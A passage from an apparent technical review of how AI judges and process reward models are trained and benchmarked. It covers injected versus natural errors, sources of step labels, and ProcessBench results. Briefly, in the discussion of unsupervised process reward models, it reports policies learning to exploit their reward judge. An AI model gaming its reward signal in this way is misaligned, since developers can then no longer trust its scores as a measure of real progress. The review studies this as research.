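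The result on reasoning is also uncertain. If 8.6% is a relative difference, like the other percentages in the paper, the gap is about 5 percentage points, which is only 1.2 standard errors on 318 pairs. This does not yet show that correct labels are worse for training judges.

### Injected and natural errors in one benchmark

M-JudgeBench allows a more direct comparison because it contains both kinds of error. For the natural errors, Chen and colleagues sampled solutions from several strong models and paired one that reached the correct final answer with one that didn't. In some pairs, both solutions come from the same model, which removes most differences in style. For the injected errors, they chose fairly easy questions that several models answered correctly. They then had a model insert one small mistake into a correct solution and told it to leave the final answer unchanged.

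OpenAI's GPT-5, in its thinking mode, picked the clean solution in 96.8% of pairs with an injected perception error and 97.5% of pairs with an injected logical fallacy. But when one model had written two short solutions, one correct and one incorrect, GPT-5 picked the correct one only 56.8% of the time, not far above guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on those pairs, at 73.6%.

The usual gap between perception and reasoning therefore disappears when both kinds of error are injected. This suggests that whether a mistake is injected or natural can matter more than its type. However, the injected fallacies may not all be reasoning errors. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the solution correctly identifies a mitochondrion, and most of the "logical" changes are false descriptions, such as an outer membrane that folds inward.

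The two tasks have a lot in common. In both, the judge sees an image, a question and two solutions by strong models. Chen and colleagues told general-purpose models such as GPT-5 to state only their decision, without showing any reasoning. But the tasks differ in several ways besides the origin of the error:

- In the injected pairs, both final answers are correct. In the natural pairs, one is wrong, so a judge that can solve the problem doesn't need to find the faulty step.
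- The injected errors are in easy questions, while a natural pair exists only if some model got the question wrong.
- The injected pairs are almost identical texts, so the judge can compare them line by line and look only at what changed.
- An injected error that leaves the final answer correct often conflicts with the steps after it, as in the altered Iceland solution.

Injection alone can't explain the 40-point gap. Part of it probably comes from showing judges the two texts side by side. On M-JudgeBench, GPT-4o caught 90.3% of the injected perception errors. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, also injected visual errors into written reasoning, but had judges score the clean and altered versions separately. GPT-4o then gave the clean version a higher score only 65% of the time on average. The comparison is rough because the questions were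 different and ties counted as failures. A better test would inject errors into solutions to difficult problems and have the same judges score each solution separately.

### Adding pairs from a tree search

Chen and colleagues found a similar split in their training results. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the 142,000 ordinary public preference pairs mentioned earlier. Then they added 13,000 pairs from a tree search, either in the same supervised training or in a later round of reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

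| Training | Injected errors | Natural errors, all pairs | Natural errors, short solutions by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 63.6 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary preference data | 92.6 | 64.6 | 57.1 |
| Ordinary data plus tree-search pairs | 90.8 | 66.9 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary data, then reinforcement learning with tree-search pairs | 92.1 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

Training on ordinary data eliminated about half of the judge's mistakes on injected errors but only 3% of its mistakes on natural ones. The actual gains may be smaller, though still greater on injected errors than on natural ones, because the paper's more detailed results imply that the untrained model scored 87.3% on injected errors and 64.2% on natural ones. A lack of reasoning examples can't explain the small gain on natural errors, since the public pairs included many.

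Ordinary data improved the detection of injected errors more than the comparison of natural solutions in five of six base models that Chen and colleagues trained. The exception was UnifiedReward, which gained 5.0 points on injected errors and 5.7 on natural solutions.

The tree search produces many natural errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes possible first steps for a problem, and each step is a branch that the model can continue in different ways. The search estimates how likely each partial solution is to lead to a correct answer, and uses these estimates to choose which branches to extend. It keeps complete solutions of both high and low quality, which gives four types: short and correct, short and wrong, long and correct, and long and wrong.

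Chen and colleagues then pair every type of correct solution with every type of wrong solution. A judge that always prefers the longer or the shorter solution can't do well on this mixture. Both solutions in a pair come from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models either.

This balance matters because training on ordinary data made the judge prefer short solutions without making it better at recognising correct ones. Accuracy rose from 65% to 90% when the correct solution was short and the wrong one long, but fell from 52% to 27% in the opposite case, so the average stayed at about 59%. After reinforcement learning with the tree-search pairs, the average was 62%.

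Adding the tree-search pairs to the supervised training made all six base models better at comparing natural solutions, by 2 points on average. The gains are small, but all six models are unlikely to have improved by chance. The pairs' contribution during reinforcement learning is less clear, because Chen and colleagues did not run that stage without them.

### Why practice on injected errors may not carry over

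An injector might produce the wrong kinds of mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether better coverage of the kinds of mistakes solves this problem. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to solve four-digit multiplications and small sudoku puzzles. To teach the models to notice their own mistakes, they injected a mistake into some training solutions, then added a statement that the last step was wrong and the correct step.

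The injector for multiplication imitated mistakes that models make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 injected mistakes for each of 100 natural ones per model, and found an exact match for at least 95% of the natural mistakes. Yet Google's Gemma 3 recognised 83% of injected mistakes in multiplication and only 20% of natural ones. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of injected mistakes and 8% of natural ones. The smallest gap was Qwen2.5's on multiplication, where it recognised 100% of injected mistakes and 78% of natural ones.

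Wu and colleagues conclude that covering the right types of mistakes isn't enough, because natural mistakes depend on their context. A model fails to carry a digit where it gives the wrong result a high probability, while an injector puts the same mistake in a random place. The injected mistake probably stands out as something the model would not have written. This fits their observation that when Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural mistake in multiplication, it often repeated the mistake.

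These were small models that checked their own work, and a judge with different weaknesses from the policy might miss fewer of the policy's natural errors. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can score high on injected errors and very low on natural errors of the same form, so developers should measure the two separately.

Injected reasoning errors can be more realistic if the later steps follow from them. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a chain of logical deductions that a program has verified. They corrupt one step and recompute all later steps as if the corrupted step were true. For most types of error, the program also confirms that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the steps before it. This gives a reliable label for the first error and avoids contradictions with later steps that would make the error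 easy to spot.

Even training on these errors transferred only weakly to mathematics. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples raised its average first-error F1 on ProcessBench from 4.1% to 19.2%, which is close to the 17% that random guessing achieves on five-step solutions. More data did help, as 5,000 examples had raised the score to only 10.0%. The method was more useful for selecting answers to logic problems. In best-of-8 selection, average accuracy rose from 52.8% with the untrained Llama as the selector to 59.1% with the trained one. Chi and Wang note that their templates may miss many of the errors that models make in open-ended reasoning.

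### Altering text and images to train perception

For perception, injecting errors has produced quick gains with little data. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, take a correct answer about an image and make two worse versions. One changes a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, but keeps the reasoning intact. The other also damages the reasoning. During training, the judge ranks all three versions and earns a higher reward the closer its ranking is to the intended order.

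Before this training, judges were more than 80% accurate at rejecting the version with both visual and reasoning errors, but their accuracy was more than 10 points lower when the only error was visual. Judges can evidently notice signs of damaged reasoning in the text without checking the image.

Training on about 3,000 examples raised the accuracy of Flex-Judge, an existing 7-billion-parameter image judge, from 76.6% to 85.7% on answers with only a visual error. To find out why, Park and colleagues also asked the judge directly about the altered detail. Cases in which it misread the image and chose the wrong answer fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, while those in which it read the image correctly but chose the wrong answer fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of visual information that the judge already had.

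This may be why perception scores rise so quickly in training. Learning to check an answer against what the model can already see should take fewer examples than learning to solve new problems. But the test used the same kind of alteration as the training data, and the advantage was much smaller on ordinary judging tasks. With 10,000 examples and the same pairwise reward, training on altered answers raised the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores from 0.404 to 0.458, while training on ordinary preference pairs raised it to 0.454. Rewarding the full ranking raised the correlation to 0.476.

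A developer can also alter the image and leave the text alone. If an answer wrongly says that a bus is blue, editing the image to show a blue bus makes the answer correct, and a judge that relies on the image should change its verdict. But the judge may not notice the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban show that this limits any test or training signal based on edited images.

In one case, Llama-3.2-Vision scored the clean text above the altered text for all 22 science questions when given the original images. Yet its verdicts changed no more often after a meaningful edit to the image than after harmless re-encoding. A test using only the edited images would wrongly suggest that the judge ignores images. Training on such images could penalise a judge for edits it can't detect. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend always pairing a test on edited images with one that injects errors into the text and leaves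 the image unchanged.

### Collecting natural errors

Developers can also collect natural perception errors. *Visual-ERM* (2026) trains a reward model for tasks in which a model's output can be turned back into an image and compared with the original. Some of its training data comes from weaker vision-language models attempting the task, so that the errors resemble those a policy makes during reinforcement learning. GPT-5-mini then lists the differences between the original and reconstructed images. Natural errors are much easier to label by comparing two images than by checking a long argument.

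For reasoning, *Critique to Verify* (2025) collects natural errors by saving a solver's attempts throughout reinforcement learning and removing duplicates. A small language model then writes a critique of each attempt. It is given the reference solution, so it does not have to solve the problem. Because the solver improves during training, the attempts should include both the obvious mistakes of a weak model and the subtler ones of a stronger model.

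A judge for a particular policy should ideally train on that policy's own recent mistakes. Injected errors are still useful for visual details and for rare mistakes that a developer would otherwise have to wait for. But the test set should contain mainly natural errors, since the judge will have to catch those in use.

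## Labelling the steps of a solution

A judge learns more from a flawed argument if someone marks where it goes wrong. Outcome supervision only labels the Iceland answer that subtracts the percentages "wrong", while process supervision also labels the first two steps right and the third wrong.

The location of the first error matters most on hard problems. Suppose 95% of a model's solutions are wrong. A judge could guess the right-or-wrong label almost every time, so the label carries only about 0.29 bits of information. If each solution has 20 steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, its location adds about 4.1 bits on average. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) make the same argument, without the numbers, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

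Step labels take more work to produce than final-answer labels, though. A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but a person or a model has to read the steps. In Lightman and colleagues' dataset, each solution has almost eleven step labels on average.

### Two early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and later steps as incorrect. After the team removed unreliable annotations, 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels remained.

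The kind of supervision had little effect on the accuracy of final answers but a much larger effect on the reasoning. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for one that learned to imitate human-written solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% from the first model contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% from the second.

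Uesato and colleagues also trained judges to choose among 96 solutions by the imitating model. Among the chosen solutions with correct answers, 4.4% contained a mistake when the judge was trained on final answers, and 3.5% when it was trained on step labels. This difference is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The judge trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps, since its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold where wrong steps often lead to right answers.

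Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from MATH. Labellers stopped at the first bad step. They mostly saw solutions that the current judge rated highly despite a wrong final answer, so each one exposed a mistake by the judge. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way gave the same results with about 2.6 times less data.

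A version of GPT-4 trained on these labels scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. Given 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent exams, it picked a correct one for 72.9% of the questions. On the same exam questions, a judge trained on final answers was right 63.8% of the time and majority voting 61.3%.

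The two judges were trained on different solutions, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels. For a cleaner comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller judges on identical solutions, using the large judge in place of human labellers. One small judge was trained on step labels, another only on whether the large judge approved every step, and a third only on whether the final answer was right. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. But training on the large judge's overall verdicts also worked clearly better than training on final-answer checks, because the large judge rejected solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Part of the benefit of process supervision therefore comes from more accurate verdicts on whole solutions, and the rest from knowing where the error is.

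Since 2023, developers have mostly replaced human labellers with automatic methods and trained reasoning models largely on final answers. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example of why step rewards have not replaced final answers. They trained a policy on step scores for problems where all its attempts failed, and on final answers for the rest. When the step scores came from a judge trained on human step labels alone, the policy averaged 59.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, about the same as before training (59.2%). Training on final answers alone raised the average to 63.0%.

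### Three sources of step labels

People are the most trusted source of step labels. For PRM800K, OpenAI admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, conclude from this that up to a quarter of the dataset's labels could be wrong. That is pessimistic, because 75% was only the entry requirement, and OpenAI kept testing labellers and removed those whose work got worse.

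Rollouts are continuations that a model writes from a partial solution. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) cuts a solution off after each step, has a model finish it eight times and compares the final answers with the answer key. Under the any-success rule, a step is good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* labelled about 440,000 solutions this way without human annotators. Its two labels, "has potential" and "no potential", accurately describe what rollouts measure.

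The third source is a stronger model that reads the solution and labels each step. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to label the work of models that search for documents and answer questions from them. Human reviewers agreed with 84% of its labels in a sample of 50 trajectories. A frontier model also checked the labels, with agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on reasoning steps.

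One explanation for the low figure is that the labellers had to decide whether a reasoning step added useful new information, which is partly a matter of opinion. Reasoning steps also made up only 10% of the sample. Still, a judge trained on such labels gets a clear signal about answers and mostly noise about reasoning, so it would improve unevenly even if it were equally easy to learn to judge both.

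Some methods label steps without people or an answer key. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, uses more computation to check each solution and derives the labels from the results.

### Why rollouts mislabel steps

If a continuation from a given step reaches the right answer with probability q, and K continuations are independent, the any-success rule labels the step good with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

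Suppose a step is wrong, but each continuation has a 20% chance of recovering from the mistake. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one recovers and the step is labelled good is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Sampling more continuations makes this error more likely, and with 32 the chance is 99.9%.

The Iceland question is even less suitable for rollouts because its answer is yes or no. If the answers from eight continuations of the wrong third step were random guesses, at least one would be right 99.6% of the time.

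Correct steps can also get wrong labels. On a problem so hard that only 5% of continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight fail 66% of the time. Using the share of successful continuations as the label doesn't solve this. The wrong step above would get 0.2 on average and the correct one 0.05, so any threshold that accepts the correct step also accepts the wrong one.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared rollout labels with the human labels in part of PRM800K. They generated continuations with seven different models, and the rollout labels matched the human ones only 61.0% to 66.5% of the time. Larger models did not help. Labels from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 matched 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable model gets stuck less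 often after a sound step but also recovers more often from a wrong one.

How bad a 65% match is depends on the share of steps that are correct. In PRM800K as a whole, that share is about 73%. If the tested part is similar, labelling every step correct would have matched people's labels more often than the rollouts did.

A more sensible label compares the success rate before and after a step. A wrong step might cut the rate from 60% to 20%, while a sound step on a hard problem might leave it unchanged at 5%. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this relative progress to label the reasoning steps of models that write software tests. When people reviewed 450 of the labels, they changed 46, or about 10%. The comparison with mathematics is loose, partly because reviewers tend to accept a label they can already see.

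### How the source of the labels affects the judge

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares judges trained on labels from all three sources. Those trained on human labels located errors best, followed by those trained on a stronger model's labels, then those trained on rollout labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an average first-error F1 of 56.5% on ProcessBench when trained on human labels from PRM800K, and 28.9% when trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels.

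Nearly all of this difference comes from the harder problems. On GSM8K, the F1 was 68.2% with human labels and 62.5% with rollout labels. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, the scores were 44.3% and 7.7%. Pisano and Navigli found the same pattern when they trained their own versions. On Omni-MATH, their rollout-trained judge passed 96.7% of flawless solutions but located the first error in only 4.0% of flawed ones. It approved almost everything, as one might expect when the training rule labels wrong steps as good.

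The two datasets differ in their solutions as well as their labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, removed this problem by training on Math-Shepherd's own solutions. They discarded the rollout labels and kept only whether each final answer was right. With their method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average F1 of 40.2%, compared with 27.8% when they trained it on the rollout labels. Training without the step labels therefore worked better, provided the method made good use of the final answers.

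Automatic labels can still work if developers filter them. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* combines rollouts with a judging model's verdicts and keeps only solutions where the two agree on the location of the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on this filtered data, reached 73.5%, well above the same base model trained on human labels. It also had about 1.5 million training examples, so filtering alone doesn't explain the improvement.

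### Attempts in 2026 to avoid human labels

Xie and colleagues kept rollouts but tried to correct the labels. They used a language model to read each successful continuation. If the continuation explicitly corrected a step, it no longer counted as evidence for that step. This raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 71%. They then trained the judge in several rounds. Wherever its score differed strongly from a label, the score replaced the label for the next round.

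With unrepaired labels, their judge had an average F1 of 30.4% on ProcessBench. Discarding the self-corrected continuations raised this to 44.3%, and the repeated rounds raised it to 57.4%. The second gain is surprising, since a judge that corrects its own labels could easily reinforce its mistakes. Some training problems may also appear in the MATH part of the benchmark, but this overlap can't explain most of the improvement, because F1 on Omni-MATH also more than doubled, from 19.9% to 42.8%.

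Pisano and Navigli got exact labels from planning puzzles such as stacking blocks or moving crates. A program can determine which actions are possible in each state and compute the shortest plan. An impossible action gets 0, one that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25, one that has to be undone gets 0.5, a valid detour gets 0.75 and an optimal action gets 1. They turned about a million of these actions into sentences and added them to existing training data.

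The reported average improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench is the mean of four relative gains. Most of it comes from the judge trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which went from 30.4% to 44.0%. Two judges trained on human labels gained a little over 2 points each, improving on GSM8K and MATH but getting slightly worse on Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gained 0.1 points. Planning puzzles seem to be a good replacement for bad labels, but they add little to good labels on hard mathematics.

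The gains were larger outside mathematics. On the five other subjects of MR-Ben, a test that includes physics, medicine and logic, the average F1 of the Qwen judge with human labels rose from 27.6% to 33.5%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5% on ProcessBench, scored only 28.2% on those subjects before it was trained on the puzzles.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, did without both step labels and answer keys. They insert a plus sign after each step that is assumed to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and read off the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to those signs. For a first error at step j, the score is

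log p⁻(j) + log p⁺(1) + … + log p⁺(j − 1),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after the given step. They score several solutions in one prompt, so that each one serves as an example for the next, and train a judge to pick the positions with the highest joint score.

The original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had an average F1 of 37% when used directly to judge one solution at a time. Training raised this to 48%, with gains of 9 to 10 points on the two easier problem sets and 13 on the two harder ones. Reasoning accuracy can therefore improve most where it starts lowest, as hallucination accuracy did in image judges.

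The unsupervised judge was also harder to exploit. Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores as the only reward. In fewer than 50 iterations, the policy learned to exploit a judge trained on human labels. With the unsupervised judge, training ran to the end without visible exploitation, although another policy did eventually exploit that judge.

Jia and colleagues' method assumes that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. The judge estimates the probability pₜ that the solution contains an error by step t. The method then averages these estimates, with weights proportional to exp(pₜ/α), to predict whether the final answer is wrong. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and α = 1, the average is 0.52, compared with 0.37 if all the weights were equal. A smaller α moves the average towards the maximum, 0.9. Using the maximum itself failed because the judge then made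 useful predictions only at the last step.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* also uses only final answers. It trains a reward model so that its score at every word predicts the score it will give the complete answer. An 8-billion-parameter version reached 44.9% on ProcessBench. Its data and base model differ from those Jia and colleagues used, so the two scores don't show which method is better.

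Gan and colleagues reduced the need for human labels without eliminating it. Their judge estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a valid argument, bₜ, and that it repairs a broken one, rₜ. If vₜ is the probability that the argument is valid after step t, then

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ × (1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁) × rₜ.

For example, if an argument is valid with probability 0.9 and the next step has a break probability of 0.3 and a repair probability of 0.1, the new value is 0.64. Human labels train the values at individual steps, and final answers train the last value. Because each value depends on the previous one, final answers also influence the earlier values.

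Trained on a fifth of PRM800K plus final answers, this judge scored 65.8% on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3% for human labels alone and 56.2% for final answers alone. But for best-of-N selection, final answers alone did almost as well as both together (74.2% against 74.4%).

Gadetsky and colleagues saw an even weaker connection between locating errors and choosing answers. They had ten process reward models each choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and all ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8% accuracy. Perfect choices would have scored 69.1%. Math-Shepherd's published judge did about as well as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, although their ProcessBench averages were 31.5% and 73.5%. A developer who tests judges only by best-of-N can therefore miss large differences in their ability to find errors.

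### Whether step labels are necessary in principle

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) challenge the assumption that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from feedback on each step. They treat reasoning as a Markov decision process, in which a policy takes an action and earns a reward at each step, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner receives every reward under process supervision, but only their sum under outcome supervision. They prove that outcome supervision needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

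The theorem requires only that the data cover the individual states and actions that a good policy would visit. Requiring the data to cover whole solutions would introduce a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a good policy takes each of 20 steps twice as often as the policy that produced the data, it writes the whole solution about a million times as often (2²⁰), so the data would contain hardly any solutions like its own.

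The proof relies on many solutions passing through the same state. Suppose a candidate reward function predicts the total reward correctly on nearly all the data. The steps before a state are independent of the steps after it, so the errors in the two parts can't reliably cancel unless each is nearly constant for that state. The candidate's totals therefore stay nearly right when a new policy combines the parts differently.

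Several assumptions limit what this means for training judges. In written reasoning, the state is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ can never reach the same state again. Covering the final states is therefore as hard as covering whole solutions. Process supervision has the same problem, so the comparison still holds, but both methods may need more data than anyone has.

The theorem is also about finding a policy with a high total reward, which doesn't require locating errors. If a reward function gives one point too many at the third step and one too few at the fourth, every total is still right, but the judge would mark the wrong step as the error. The theorem also assumes that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. A final-answer check violates this whenever a correct answer rests on bad reasoning, as about half did on the hardest problems in ProcessBench. A polynomial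 factor can also be large. If it were the square of the length, a 50-step solution would need 2,500 times as much data.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. An experiment in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* supports this. Jia, Fang and colleagues took human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and kept only whether each solution contained an error, not where it was. With α = 0.2, their judge located first errors almost as well as one trained on every step label. Other values of α did worse, and nothing indicates that they chose 0.2 without looking at the benchmark.

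Even with this result, someone has to read a whole solution to know that it contains no errors. Labelling a solution by its final answer takes less work, but Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that judges trained on such labels still perform worse than those trained on human step labels.

### First-error scores from easy to hard problems

Three benchmarks test how well judges find faulty steps. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, listed here from easiest to hardest. The errors in the solutions occurred naturally.

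*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests models on different kinds of errors that a language model inserted into solutions from PRM800K. Its overall score averages an F1 score for correct reasoning and one for faulty reasoning, which can differ widely. In Pisano and Navigli's tests, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 91.5% on the first and 39.4% on the second.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to current use. It consists of solutions by frontier models to recent, open-ended competition problems, many of which ask for a proof. The problems often have no final answer to compare against, and each step has to be sufficiently justified as well as correct. Labelling took more than 500 hours of human work. Among the 29 judges tested, most open models performed much worse than the closed ones.

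The table shows the first-error F1 on ProcessBench in percent. The last five rows are from 2026.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general model | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general model | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| o1-mini, general reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rollout labels | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
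| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, filtered labels | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Weakest-link training, final answers only | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| Unsupervised, 14B | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Noise-aware training, 7B | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
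| Human labels plus planning puzzles, 7B | 77.3 | 70.1 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B plus planning puzzles | 83.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 73.6 |

The 2026 methods mostly made labels cheaper and did not raise the highest scores. The best of them scored 73.6%, practically the same as the 2025 judge it started from. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024, still scores far higher than all the process reward models here, although nobody trained it specifically for this task. It reasons at length before giving a verdict, while these judges score each step immediately. Frontier models at the end of 2026 are much stronger than o1-mini, so the low scores on olympiad problems show the limits of small judges that don't write out their reasoning, not those of AI judges in general.

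### Missed errors and false alarms

The F1 combines two accuracies, and the next table separates them. Each figure is the average over the four problem sets, in percent.

| Judge | First error located in flawed solutions | Flawless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rollout labels (Pisano and Navigli's version) | 20.8 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human labels | 41.7 | 89.7 |
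| The same with graded labels | 54.2 | 69.3 |
| Noise-aware training, 7B | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 62.7 | 88.8 |

Most of these judges lose more points on flawed solutions than on flawless ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B falls 37 points short of a perfect score on flawed solutions and 11 points short on flawless ones. On Omni-MATH, it locates the first error in 55.2% of flawed solutions and accepts 83.0% of flawless ones, for an F1 of 66.3%. Accepting every flawless solution would raise the F1 only to 71%, while locating every first error would raise it to 91%.

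Some failures on flawed solutions are also false alarms, because a judge that flags a sound step before the real error gets no credit. The accuracies don't show how often this happens, but they give a rough upper limit. The judge rejects 17% of flawless Omni-MATH solutions, and a flawed solution usually has fewer sound steps before its first error than a flawless one has in total. If the judge is equally likely to flag a sound step in either kind of solution, early false alarms explain at most about 17 of the 45 percentage points it loses on flawed solutions. In the remaining failures, it accepts the faulty step.

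A trained judge can instead be better at finding errors than at passing flawless solutions. Pisano and Navigli's Llama-3.1-8B, trained on human labels, locates 43.7% of first errors on OlympiadBench but passes only 31.3% of flawless solutions. Long solutions make this worse because each sound step is another one the judge could wrongly flag.

Training choices can also make a judge miss fewer errors but reject more correct solutions, or the reverse, without making it much better overall. PRM800K has a neutral label for steps that are ambiguous, or acceptable but unhelpful. When Pisano and Navigli kept this label as an intermediate grade instead of counting it as correct, the share of first errors that Qwen2.5-Math-7B located rose by 13 points, but the share of flawless solutions it passed fell by 20 points. They credit the graded labels with the rise in average F1 from 56.5% to 60.6%. On OlympiadBench,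 the share of flawless solutions passed fell from 87.3% to 56.0%, and F1 rose by only 1.3 points. Most of the change there could have come from the judge flagging steps more readily.

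## Letting the judge reason, use tools or see a reference

OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before giving a verdict, beat every process reward model in the last comparison. Developers have therefore trained judges to reason first. They have also tried asking a judge several times, showing it a reference solution, and letting it run code or a formal proof checker. Most of these methods help more with mathematics and code than with remembered facts, so they can narrow the gap where exact rules apply.

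### Training a judge to think before its verdict

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a program can compute. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the J1 judge on pairs of answers where they already knew which was better. The judge reads the request and both answers, writes out its reasoning and picks a winner. Its reward is 1 if it picks the better answer and 0 otherwise, and the reasoning itself isn't scored.

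The judge writes several judgements of each pair. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each judgement's reward with the group's average, then makes the judgements above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the judgements are right, or all are wrong, the judge learns nothing from that pair.

J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the two answers. Much of its improvement may come from better reasoning in general. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested Llama models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but not trained as judges. On PPE Correctness, the 70B version scored 71.1%, compared with 65.7% for the ordinary Llama and 72.9% for J1, so imitation alone produced three quarters of J1's gain. But on JudgeBench, the model trained by imitation scored slightly below the ordinary Llama, while J1 scored 11 points above it.

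A stricter version of the reward, given only when the judge is right in both orders, made the 8B judge more consistent but no better at recognising right answers. The share of PPE Correctness pairs it got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, and the share on which its verdict changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. When its verdict stayed the same in both orders, the judge was right about 62% of the time with either reward.

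J1 gained more on mathematics than on exam knowledge, but reinforcement learning gave the image judge R1-Reward no such advantage on reasoning.

Training on verdicts can also make a model better at solving problems. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 40,000 judging examples and reports that the resulting model matched or beat models trained directly on visual reasoning problems. This suggests that the judge learned more than what bad answers tend to look like.

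### Step judges that write out their checks

A step judge can also reason before giving its verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a method in which the model first writes a check of the step, then scores it based on that check. For the Iceland answer, the judge could redo the calculation in writing before rejecting the step that gives 440,000.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained such a judge, ThinkPRM, with few labels. They had a reasoning model write checks of solutions from PRM800K, and kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. They also discarded very long checks. After training on a thousand checks with about 8,000 step labels, ThinkPRM beat a judge that started from the same model but scored steps without reasoning first and had trained on 712,000 labels. It led by up to 8 F1 points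 on ProcessBench.

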